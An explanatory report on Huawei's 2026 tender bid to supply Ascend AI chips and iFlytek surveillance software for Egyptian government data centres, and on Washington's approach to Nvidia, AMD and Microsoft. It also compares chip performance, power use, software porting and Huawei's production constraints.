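# Huawei's 2026 bid to build Egypt's AI data centres with Ascend chips, and the US response

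## What happened, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

On 26 August 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, had offered to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) for the Egyptian government. Huawei was responding to a government tender and offered 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips for military, surveillance and other public-sector uses. The US State Department wanted an American alternative and had contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about assembling one. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that Egypt has picked a winner or turned Huawei down. The Egyptian government has meanwhile announced other data centre projects, including a $1 billion one using Nvidia technology, but that project is separate from the tender.

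Nearly everything known about the offer comes from that one Bloomberg article, which Mackenzie Hawkins reported from documents and people familiar with the matter. The fullest retellings are The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* and, in Arabic, Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*. Both draw on Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Huawei declined to comment, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

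Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, wrote that the US government had responded with "a rival offer". TheCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* introduced Egypt as the first country with bids from both superpowers, but later described only an approach to three companies. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* was more careful, reporting that nobody had confirmed a competing US bid and that none of the three companies had confirmed it would take part. There may have been an American bid since, but no public account documents one.

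### The companies and governments involved

Huawei is the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment and Nvidia's largest Chinese rival in AI chips. It had worked in Egypt for decades before this bid, and in 2024 it opened a cloud region in Cairo, a group of local data centres whose computing power it rents out. In April 2026 it held a summit in Egypt on AI data centres and released a reference design for building them in North Africa, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). Its partner in the bid is iFlytek, a Chinese company that sells speech recognition and surveillance technology.

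On the American side, Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips and AMD is its main US competitor. Microsoft would play a different role, since its main business here is running data centres and selling cloud services and software from them. It has faced a similar situation in the United Arab Emirates. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) recounts that the state-backed AI company G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft.

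The US State Department, which conducts diplomacy, approached the companies. The Commerce Department writes the export rules for AI chips and decides on licences.

Egypt's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology handles digital policy. Its minister, Raafat Hindi (also spelled Hendy), met a US consortium of data centre developers in September 2026, according to Egyptian state media cited by Lee. It is unclear how much say Hindi has over the Huawei offer. Neither The Next Web nor Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* names the ministry that issued the tender.

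### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. An AI model is, in practice, a huge collection of numbers, and a computer has to multiply large tables of those numbers together to use or change the model. A laptop's main processor can do this, but slowly, because it is designed for a wide variety of jobs that mostly run one step after another. An accelerator is less flexible but faster at this kind of arithmetic. The best chip in Huawei's offer, the Ascend 950DT, is an accelerator.

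An AI data centre is a building full of AI chips. Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, told Alhurra that an ordinary data centre mainly stores information and runs routine programs such as databases and accounting, while an AI data centre can analyse large amounts of video, images and text, and train models to find patterns in them.

Training is the computation that creates or adjusts a model, and inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. Huawei and iFlytek proposed, among other things, a system that recognises vehicles in street-camera footage. To train such a model, engineers feed it many pictures whose contents they already know. For each batch, the chips compute the model's guesses and measure how far off they are, and the software then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training stops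 when the guesses are good enough. Inference starts when, for example, the police connect the cameras. The model's numbers then stay fixed, and each new image passes through the model to produce an answer. Training is a big job that needs repeating only when someone wants a better model, but inference uses computing power for as long as people use the system.

Huawei offered 1,408 chips for training AI models and 600 for inference, which means running models after they have been developed. Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) wrongly described the 600 chips as a system "designed to control AI models as they are developed".

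A cluster is a group of AI chips on one fast network, all working on the same task. Training a large model on a single chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. Each chip takes a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips exchange results at every step. A slow network leaves chips idle, so a thousand poorly connected chips can do much less work than their number suggests. Inference is usually easier to divide, because chips can handle separate requests independently. In Huawei's offer, the 600 inference chips would form two clusters. Azzam noted that some American and European facilities contain tens of thousands of processors, and Bloomberg estimated that all 2,008 Ascend chips together would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's best in training.

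Developers often describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, measured in megawatts. One megawatt can run 500 two-kilowatt heaters. This measure is convenient because owners can replace the chips every few years, but a grid connection and a cooling system are much harder to change. The Nvidia-based centre that Egypt announced in September has a target of 200 megawatts, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026).

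A current high-end AI chip needs very roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 200 megawatts could power something like 100,000 of them. At the same rate, Huawei's 2,008 chips would need about four megawatts. The true figure for Ascend chips will differ, but not by enough to close that gap. However, 200 megawatts is a target for the finished site, and we can't tell from it how many chips will be running in the first year. The same caution applies to the "five to seven" large data centres that Egypt plans to build over the next four to five years (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven 'Mega Data Centres', Targets Exports by 2030*).

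### Tenders, sovereignty and export rules

In a government tender, a public body describes what it wants to buy, companies send in proposals, and the public body chooses one or none. Huawei's proposal in the Egyptian tender included a 102-page presentation and a 12-month building schedule. It is an offer under consideration, not a contract or a trial of the chips. On the eve of the Chinese president's visit to Cairo at the start of September, Alhurra reported that Egypt had not disclosed the value of the offer, whether an American proposal had arrived, or when it expected to decide.

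Governments that buy their own AI data centres often want sovereign AI, which means computing on the country's own territory and under its own legal or operational control. Malaysia's government, for example, considered Huawei's Ascend chips for a national project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) and managed by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The aim was to keep sensitive government information inside the country.

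Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that having the servers in Egypt does not guarantee local control of the software, the system updates or the encryption keys, which unlock protected data.

Whoever supplies a data centre keeps some influence after the sale because the buyer still needs software, maintenance and upgrades. Adeli (2026) argued in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that one company may end up providing all of these, along with the next generation of hardware. Changing suppliers later could mean rebuilding part of the system at great expense. Azzam thought this risk applied to Western suppliers too.

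An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item abroad, and it can carry conditions. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish these requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to expect. Shipments of American AI chips to Egypt also need a licence, so an American offer would depend on the US government first for diplomacy and then for permission to deliver.

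The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of US-controlled goods need a licence. Huawei and iFlytek have both been on it since 2019, for different stated reasons. The list restricts what other companies may sell to Huawei. It does not by itself forbid Egypt to buy from Huawei, though the usual press term, "blacklisted", can suggest that it does. The Commerce Department has separately warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls. It is not known whether American officials have raised that warning with Egypt.

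### Timeline

Huawei and Egyptian officials were still talking in October, a month after the Nvidia deal was announced.

- 2023: The United States begins to require a licence for AI chips bound for Egypt, one of about 40 countries in that category.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department warns that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls, then removes those words during a dispute with China, as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reported.
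- 26 August 2026: Bloomberg reports Huawei's offer to Egypt and the State Department's approach to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.
- 1 September 2026: China's president, Xi Jinping, arrives in Cairo for his first visit in a decade, during which he and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agree to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology.
- 9 September 2026: Egypt announces the $1 billion Nvidia-based data centre, its first large-scale one for AI according to Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026).
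- 24 September 2026: The communications ministry is preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on AI, computing and digital skills, reports Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*.
- 13 October 2026: Al-Dostor's *"القومي للاتصالات" وهواوي يبحثان التعاون في تطوير البنية التحتية الرقمية والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports talks between Egypt's telecoms regulator and Huawei on digital infrastructure and AI.
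- 17 November 2026: The US company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties are to build a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's New Administrative Capital, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026).

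## What did Huawei offer Egypt, and was Egypt testing its chips?

Huawei offered the Egyptian government one large pool of AI chips to train models, two smaller clusters to run those models, and surveillance software in partnership with iFlytek. The reporting describes a bid in a tender, not a test of the chips. The idea that Egypt was testing the chips probably comes from misreading the coverage, which often uses "test" for other things.

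### The contents of the bid

The largest item is 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for what The Next Web calls an AI training cloud. The Next Web identifies them as the 950DT, which ranks above the 910C, the top Ascend model a year earlier. In a cloud, the chips usually form a shared pool, so an agency can request some through software to train a model and release them afterwards, without needing its own machine.

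The other 600 chips would run finished models, and Huawei left open whether they would be 950-series chips or the older 910B. None of the accounts explains why. Huawei may have wanted to give the buyer a cheaper option, or it may not have known how many new chips it could spare. The offer therefore included between 1,408 and 2,008 new chips. Bloomberg's estimate of how the order compares with Nvidia's chips, as Al-Eqtisadiah reports it, treats all 2,008 as 950DTs, so an order that included 910Bs would presumably fall short of that estimate.

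It is also unclear why there would be two inference clusters. One guess is that they would serve different users, such as the military and the civilian ministries. Another is that they would sit in different places so that one could take over if the other failed.

About 70% of the chips are for training. That share is surprisingly high, because Huawei has told African customers to expect a shift towards inference. Cui Hong, who directs the company's data centre integration department, predicted that inference would use more computing power than training by 2026, iAfrica reported. Perhaps the Egyptian government wants to develop several models of its own. But chips that can train a model can generally run one too, so the operator could move some of the 1,408 to inference when nobody is training.

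Huawei's schedule for the whole project is 12 months, presumably from the signing of a contract, though the accounts don't specify a starting point. The schedule is consistent with the company's general sales claims. iAfrica reported that Huawei's semi-prefabricated method, in which crews assemble large factory-made sections on site, takes under 10 months. Both figures come from Huawei, and neither is a record of what it has achieved with Ascend chips abroad. At very roughly four megawatts, the project might fit inside part of an existing data centre, and much of the work would then be installation rather than construction.

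iFlytek's part includes software to recognise vehicles and people. The company already knew one possible customer. iFLYTEK (2023) recounts a joint research project that it began with Egypt's communications ministry in 2020, covering Arabic speech recognition, speech synthesis and translation between Chinese and Arabic. That helps to explain why Huawei might choose iFlytek as a partner for Egypt, but it is weak evidence about which ministry issued the tender.

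The intended users are the military, surveillance bodies and other parts of the public sector. Azzam, the technology management specialist, told Alhurra that the 2,008 chips could support medium-sized government and business applications, and that universities and startups could build on the centre if they gained access to it. The accounts of the bid don't mention any such access.

### Documents and unnamed people

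Hawkins wrote the Bloomberg article with contributions from Gao Yuan and Matt Day, and relied on both documents and unnamed people. Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic translation of much of the article helps separate the two kinds of source because it keeps many of the attributions that shorter retellings drop.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1,408 training chips, 600 inference chips in two clusters | Documents and people familiar with the matter |
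| 12-month schedule | Documents |
| Recognition software and city-wide monitoring | Documents, including a 102-page presentation |
| Military, surveillance and other public-sector uses | Documents and people, according to Alhurra; Al-Eqtisadiah gives no specific source |
| State Department's approach to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft | People who asked for anonymity because the talks were confidential |
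| Huawei's strategy in Africa largely follows Beijing's diplomatic ties | One person familiar with the company's approach |

The documents are good evidence of what Huawei proposed but much weaker evidence of what Egypt wants, because a sales presentation contains whatever the seller hopes to sell. The tender specification would show what Egypt asked for, but the published accounts don't quote it. Egypt may have requested the surveillance functions, or Huawei and iFlytek may have added them to make a bigger package. One slide carries the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which may just be left over from earlier sales work in China.

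Adeli wrote that "a tender document in Cairo" had revealed the bid. That wording suggests an official Egyptian record, which would be stronger evidence. The Next Web and Al-Eqtisadiah refer only to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, without saying who wrote or supplied each one.

The American side of the story relies more heavily on anonymous sources, whose nationalities and employers are not public. Some of them may have wanted to publicize the Huawei offer in the week before Xi's visit, when it would put the most pressure on American companies to respond. Their account could still be true, but this possible motive is a reason to want confirmation, which the companies have not given. Microsoft and Huawei declined to comment, and Nvidia, AMD and iFlytek did not respond. A State Department spokesperson said on the record only that Egypt was "one of dozens of countries" with which it was discussing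 American AI.

Neither The Next Web's account nor Alhurra's, which was published five days after the Bloomberg article, includes a denial. The claim that Huawei made this bid looks solid because detailed documents support it. The extent of the American effort is less certain.

### The question of a trial

Organisations often test expensive computers before buying them. The supplier lends a few servers or gives the buyer's engineers remote access to some, and the engineers run their own programs and record speed, errors and power use. For Egypt, a trial could show whether software written for Nvidia chips would work properly on Ascend chips.

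The Next Web, Alhurra and Channel Insider describe what Huawei would supply if it won, and mention no pilot, loan or benchmark run of Ascend chips in Egypt. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026) likewise describes a bid to supply chips for Egyptian government systems. Huawei and a ministry could have arranged a trial privately, but a claim that Egypt was testing the chips needs separate evidence.

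The confusion could have come from the web address of Bloomberg's article, which Adeli links to. It includes the words "ascend chips test us tech diplomacy", meaning that the chips are a test of American diplomacy. Someone who reads only the first three words could think that the chips were being tested.

An Al-Eqtisadiah subheading translates as "Egypt tests global demand for Huawei's chips", which is about whether foreign governments will buy them. The same article predicts that the outcome of the contest will test what the chips can do, which is closer to literally testing them but concerns the future.

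Testing also came up at Huawei's summit in Egypt in April 2026, where Ahmed Fahmy, the general manager of the company developing Egypt's New Administrative Capital, spoke about opening the city's technology platforms to African businesses. By Huawei's account, he urged them to "implement and test" new systems there, for example in factories and freight transport, and wanted to make the city a "Living Lab". This was a general invitation to businesses, not a government evaluation of Ascend chips.

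A trial in Egypt would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that there are no known earlier exports of Ascend chips, since even a few test servers shipped to Cairo would have been an export. Egyptian engineers could have tested the chips remotely, but there is no report of that either.

### What is still undisclosed

The published accounts omit most of the commercial terms, so outsiders can't judge whether the bid is good value or how likely it is to succeed.

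- The price. Azzam called Huawei's processors a less expensive alternative to Nvidia's, and Adeli thought that Huawei would probably be cheaper than an American supplier. Both may be right, but nobody can check this against the actual offer. Alhurra mentions Huawei's plan to invest $300 million in Egypt over five years, and a separate Egyptian-Chinese technology fund with a target of up to $300 million. Neither figure is the price of the bid.
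- The financing. Egypt might pay from its budget, borrow from a Chinese bank or pay Huawei over several years for a service. A generous loan could make an expensive bid attractive, so the price alone would not settle how the offer compares with a rival one.
- The sites. Even their number is uncertain. Most accounts refer to data centres in the plural, but Business Today Egypt described a single large one. The training pool and the two inference clusters could share a building or occupy three.
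- The agency that issued the tender. Bloomberg sent questions to Egypt's foreign ministry, but that does not make the foreign ministry the buyer. Knowing the agency would help to show whether the project is mainly military, mainly for the police or a general government cloud.
- The other bidders. The accounts itemise only Huawei's offer, although Lee also refers to a rival one from Washington. Another company could have bid with Nvidia or AMD chips without any help from the State Department.
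- The deadline for offers and the date of the decision. If the deadline had already passed when the State Department began calling companies, Egypt might have had to extend or reopen the tender to admit an American consortium.

### Two possible firsts

Bloomberg reported that the project could become the first known export of Ascend chips. Egypt would have to accept the bid, and Huawei would have to deliver the chips. It might not be the first actual export, because Huawei could have sold chips privately or moved them into one of its own data centres abroad without outsiders finding out.

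Huawei's failed attempts to export its chips support the claim. In 2025, it approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It was offering 910B chips, reportedly in the low thousands, but had not finalised any deals when Digital Watch published *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*. Malaysia announced a national AI system with Huawei chips that year but distanced itself from the project after the White House objected, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg concluded at the time that Huawei did not appear to have completed any Ascend exports.

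Bloomberg's claim, as Al-Eqtisadiah and Alhurra report it, covers Ascend chips of any kind and quantity, but some later versions are narrower. Business Today Egypt called the project Huawei's first "major" export deal for its advanced AI chips, which allows for smaller deals before it. Adeli wrote of the first known export of Huawei's "most advanced" Ascend processors, which allows for earlier sales of older models. Another country could still receive Ascend chips before Egypt does. Huawei promoted the 950 series at an event in South Korea in 2025, and the head of its Latin American cloud business has said that it is studying whether to sell the chips in that region.

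The other possible first, according to Bloomberg, is a direct contest between the United States and China for the same government AI data centre tender. That would require an American bid, and accounts differ on whether there was one. Lee reported in mid-September that Washington had responded with "a rival offer", but in late August neither Channel Insider nor Alhurra could confirm one. Brazil is building one Chinese and one American AI supercomputer, according to The Next Web, but these are separate machines, so Brazil is not an earlier example of the two countries competing for the same tender.

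## How capable are the chips, and can Huawei deliver them?

Huawei could probably make 2,008 chips for Egypt without much difficulty, and they would be good enough for recognition software, Arabic-language services and medium-sized models. But they are far behind Nvidia's. In the 16-bit arithmetic that engineers often use for training, the whole order would match three or four racks of Nvidia's newest chips. A much larger order would be harder to fill, because Huawei can't make enough of these chips even for its Chinese customers.

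### Four measures of a chip

Makers usually state a chip's speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of operations per second. This figure means little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to multiply, so a chip might do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Comparing one chip's 4-bit figure with another's 16-bit figure therefore overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of about four.

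Memory size limits how much of a model fits on one chip. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 70 gigabytes (GB) if each is stored in 8 bits. That fits on an Ascend 950DT, which has 96 GB, but not on a 910B, which has 64 GB at most.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its calculating circuits. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip typically has to fetch every parameter again. At 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), a 950DT can fetch 70 GB of parameters about 57 times a second. Without special techniques, one user can't get more than about 57 tokens a second from that chip, however fast its arithmetic is.

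Some jobs, including training any large model, are too big for one chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters. The table compares the two chips in Huawei's bid with Rubin, the leading Nvidia chip on sale in 2026.

| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 910B | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations (PFLOPS) | 0.49 | 0.28–0.40 | 4 |
| 8-bit floating-point calculations (PFLOPS) | 0.92 | Unsupported | 17.5 |
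| Memory size (GB) | 96 | 32–64 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4 | 0.8–1.6 | 19.2 |
| Link speed, both directions (TB/s) | 1.68 | 0.39 | 3 |

The 950DT's calculation speeds are the totals for a 64-chip cabinet on Huawei's product page, divided by 64. The Rubin column comes from Nvidia's specifications and leaves out "sparse" figures, which assume the chip can skip some of the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compiled most of the 910B figures from Huawei's technical documents, and the ranges cover different versions of the chip. The 910B's link speed comes from *昇腾 910B*, a page on EvoKernel's unofficial specifications site. That speed is plausible because Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists exactly twice as much for the 910C, which has two processor dies.

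The 950DT on the product page is slightly weaker than the one Huawei announced. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised 144 GB of memory, one petaflop at 8-bit precision and 2 TB/s links. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, attributes the smaller memory to shorter memory stacks, which suit what Chinese suppliers can currently make. Published accounts of the bid don't specify which version Egypt would get.

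### What the order adds up to

The 1,408 training chips would fill exactly 22 of Huawei's 64-chip cabinets, which suggests that Huawei designed this part of the bid around that cabinet. Each cabinet delivers 31.1 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so the training cloud would have 684 PFLOPS, equal to 171 Rubins at 4 PFLOPS each. The other figures in the next table are calculated the same way, on the assumption that the 600 inference chips would also be 950DTs.

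| Measure | 1,408 training chips | All 2,008 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations | 684 PFLOPS, or 171 Rubins | 976 PFLOPS, or 244 Rubins |
| 8-bit calculations | 1,294 PFLOPS, or 74 Rubins | 1,845 PFLOPS, or 105 Rubins |
| Memory size | 135 TB, or 469 Rubins | 193 TB, or 669 Rubins |
| Memory bandwidth | 5,632 TB/s, or 293 Rubins | 8,032 TB/s, or 418 Rubins |

Bloomberg's estimate of "a few hundred top Nvidia processors", which The Next Web relayed, is about right for 16-bit calculations. It overstates Huawei's computing power at 8 bits, which some developers now use for much of their training. One Nvidia rack of 72 Rubins delivers 1,260 PFLOPS at 8 bits, nearly as much as all 22 Huawei cabinets.

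Bloomberg may have meant Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the performance of Huawei's 910C at a third of a Blackwell's, and that of 384 Huawei chips at 300 PFLOPS. On those figures, a Blackwell delivers about 2.3 PFLOPS at 16 bits, and the Egyptian order would equal about 420 Blackwells. At 8 bits, the order would equal about 930 of Nvidia's H100s, which began shipping in 2022.

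These figures are all theoretical peaks, and Huawei's chips have tended to fall further below their peaks than Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggested about 80%. If the 950DT also lost a quarter of its relative performance, the full order would be equivalent to about 180 Rubins instead of 244. There is no comparable public test of the 950DT, so this is only a guess.

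Replacing the 600 inference chips with 910Bs would lower the 16-bit total only slightly, from 244 Rubins to between 213 and 231. It would matter much more for running models, because the inference clusters would lose at least 60% of their memory bandwidth and would not support 8-bit floating-point numbers. An Egyptian official who looked only at total computing power could easily miss this.

Huawei puts power use at about 100 kilowatts (kW) per cabinet, so the training chips need about 2.2 megawatts (MW), and all 2,008 chips would need about 3.1 MW. With an assumed 30% added for cooling and electrical losses, the training cloud would need roughly 2.9 MW and the whole system roughly 4.1 MW. The total would probably be nearer 3.5 MW if 910Bs handled inference, since EvoKernel lists them at only 400 watts each, excluding the rest of the server.

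### The models Egypt could train and run

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If all 1,408 chips worked on one model for 90 days at 30% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to train a model of about 115 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, or one of 30 billion parameters on about 9 trillion tokens. Developers often prefer the smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run afterwards. The training cloud's 135 TB of memory would be enough for either model, since training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or under 2 TB for the larger one.

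The Egyptian cluster is far too small to train a frontier model. It would need almost six years to repeat the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024 that took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training now takes tens of thousands of chips.

But Egypt has little reason to train a model from scratch when it can download a capable one and adapt it. Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens of text, such as Arabic legal and government documents, would take the cluster under six hours on the same assumptions. Preparing and checking the text would take far longer. Recognition models for street cameras are usually much smaller. So 1,408 training chips look like plenty for the uses in the bid, perhaps more than Egypt needs, unless several ministries wanted to train large models at once.

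For inference, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter. One cabinet of 950DTs has about 6 TB, enough for the model and the working memory it needs to answer many users at once. The 600 inference chips could therefore run about nine copies of a very large model, or hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter one. How many people they could serve depends on the length of the requests and how long users will wait, so any single figure would be misleading.

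### Linking many weaker chips

Xu has conceded that Huawei's chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's. According to TahawulTech, he argued that Huawei could still deliver the most powerful systems on the market by joining many chips into a "SuperPoD" that software can treat as one computer. Huawei has some evidence for this. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the older 910C chips, five times as many as the 72 in an Nvidia Blackwell rack. Each 910C is a third as strong as a Blackwell chip, but SemiAnalysis calculated that the whole system delivers almost twice the rack's 16-bit computing power.

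Comparisons between whole systems can also mislead. Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, built from 950DTs, would have 6.7 times the computing power of the system Nvidia planned for late 2026, but by his figures it would also have 56.8 times as many processors. It would fill 160 cabinets and take up 1,000 square metres, while the Nvidia system is a single rack.

Very large groups of chips are prone to network congestion. Inside an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it uses layers, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and more switches joining the groups. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei's figure of 1.68 TB/s counts both directions,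 so each chip can send about 0.84 TB/s into the network, though the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much the congestion affects performance.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this design well. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts. Engineers can spread those parts over many chips, and most messages between the chips are tiny. Epoch AI thinks a large Huawei system could do well on such models if the software keeps most traffic local, but considers the evidence from real use too limited to assume that this makes up for the weaker chips.

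Xu announced a SuperPoD of up to 8,192 chips, but Huawei's product page offers versions with 64 or up to 1,024. The training cloud for Egypt has 1,408 chips, so Huawei might install one group of 1,024 and six cabinets of 64, or use some other combination, with a slower network between the parts. The slower network would be a nuisance for one huge training job but hardly noticeable for several medium-sized ones.

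The approach also uses a lot of power. Nvidia rates a Rubin rack at 227 kW, so it delivers about 1.27 PFLOPS per kilowatt at 16 bits. Huawei's cabinet delivers 0.31, about a quarter as much. At 8 bits, Nvidia's rack delivers more than nine times as much per kilowatt as Huawei's. It would take 3.4 Nvidia racks, using under 0.8 MW, to match the 16-bit performance of all 2,008 Ascend chips, whose cabinets use 3.1 MW.

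Still, the extra power would cost too little to decide a purchase of this size. Running another 2.4 MW all year at an assumed five cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1 million. The chips alone would cost about $40 million at $20,000 each, which is Epoch AI's assumption in the absence of an official price. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, at about $40,000. By its estimates, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as the Ascend, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A buyer who mostly wants to run language models might therefore find the Ascend a reasonable deal, even though it looks like a poor one for training.

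### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's software layer between an AI program and the chip. Programmers use it to write kernels, which are short programs that run on the chip, and it comes with many ready-made ones. CANN is Huawei's equivalent. A program written directly in CUDA won't run on an Ascend chip, but many AI developers write only in a framework such as PyTorch, which selects the right kernels for them.

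| What the customer already has | What a move to Ascend involves |
|---|---|
| Training data | No change |
| Trained models in standard formats | Usually no change to the numbers themselves; formats made for Nvidia chips need conversion |
| PyTorch programs that use common operations | Huawei's adapter and small edits, then testing for speed and accuracy |
| Custom CUDA kernels | Rewriting or replacement |
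| Nvidia tools for serving models and connecting chips | Replacement with tools that support Ascend |
| Ordinary programs compiled for Intel or AMD processors | Recompiling, because Huawei's own processors use the Arm design |

Adapting the bid's surveillance software to Ascend chips might take little work. CSET lists iFlytek among the buyers of the 910B, so the company has had years to adapt its programs. Egyptian universities and startups would be more likely to have trouble, since much published research code is written for Nvidia chips.

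Huawei has tried to make the move easier. It promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025 so that outside programmers could find and fix faults, and according to Epoch AI it has since opened many of the components. It is also adding Ascend support to PyTorch and to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 series has hardware for the style of programming that CUDA uses. In TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise*, a Huawei vice president called the 950DT simpler to program than its predecessors, which is a sales claim but a believable one given the hardware change.

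DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia. Few customers will have more skilled engineers than DeepSeek or more help from Huawei. But that attempt came before the 950DT, and DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of the new chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). That plan suggests DeepSeek considers the software usable, though it may intend the chips mainly for inference, which is less demanding than training.

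### Why Huawei can't make more chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Printing the finest patterns requires lithography machines that US and allied export controls keep out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. This is slower and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's dies, fits 224 million.

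Huawei used to get around this by also having TSMC make its dies. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million for it in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Huawei can no longer use TSMC, so it now depends much more heavily on SMIC.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is the next problem. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so a bigger die is more likely to have one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die, roughly the size of those in the 950, would have a yield of about 35%, and a 665 mm² die, roughly the size of those in the 910C, about 18%. This probably explains why Huawei made the new dies smaller. A factory can also salvage a faulty die by switching off the broken parts. CSET suspects this may be why the 910B has only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the first 910.

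Memory is currently the tightest limit. Fast AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. South Korean companies make much of the world's supply, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted its sale to China. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei responded by splitting the 950 series in two. The 950PR uses slower memory that is easier to get, while the 950DT, the chip offered to Egypt, uses the scarce HBM.

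### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Half of Huawei's chips would be 950PRs and 430,000 would be 910Cs. About 320,000 would be 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled memory, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's total output would provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and at most 6%.

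McGuire's estimates, from December 2025, are similar. In his median case, Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026, with under 3% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. In his deliberately aggressive case, it makes two million, more than Epoch AI's median, and still reaches only about 4%. He also expected the lead of Nvidia's best chip over Huawei's to grow from five times to seventeen times by 2027.

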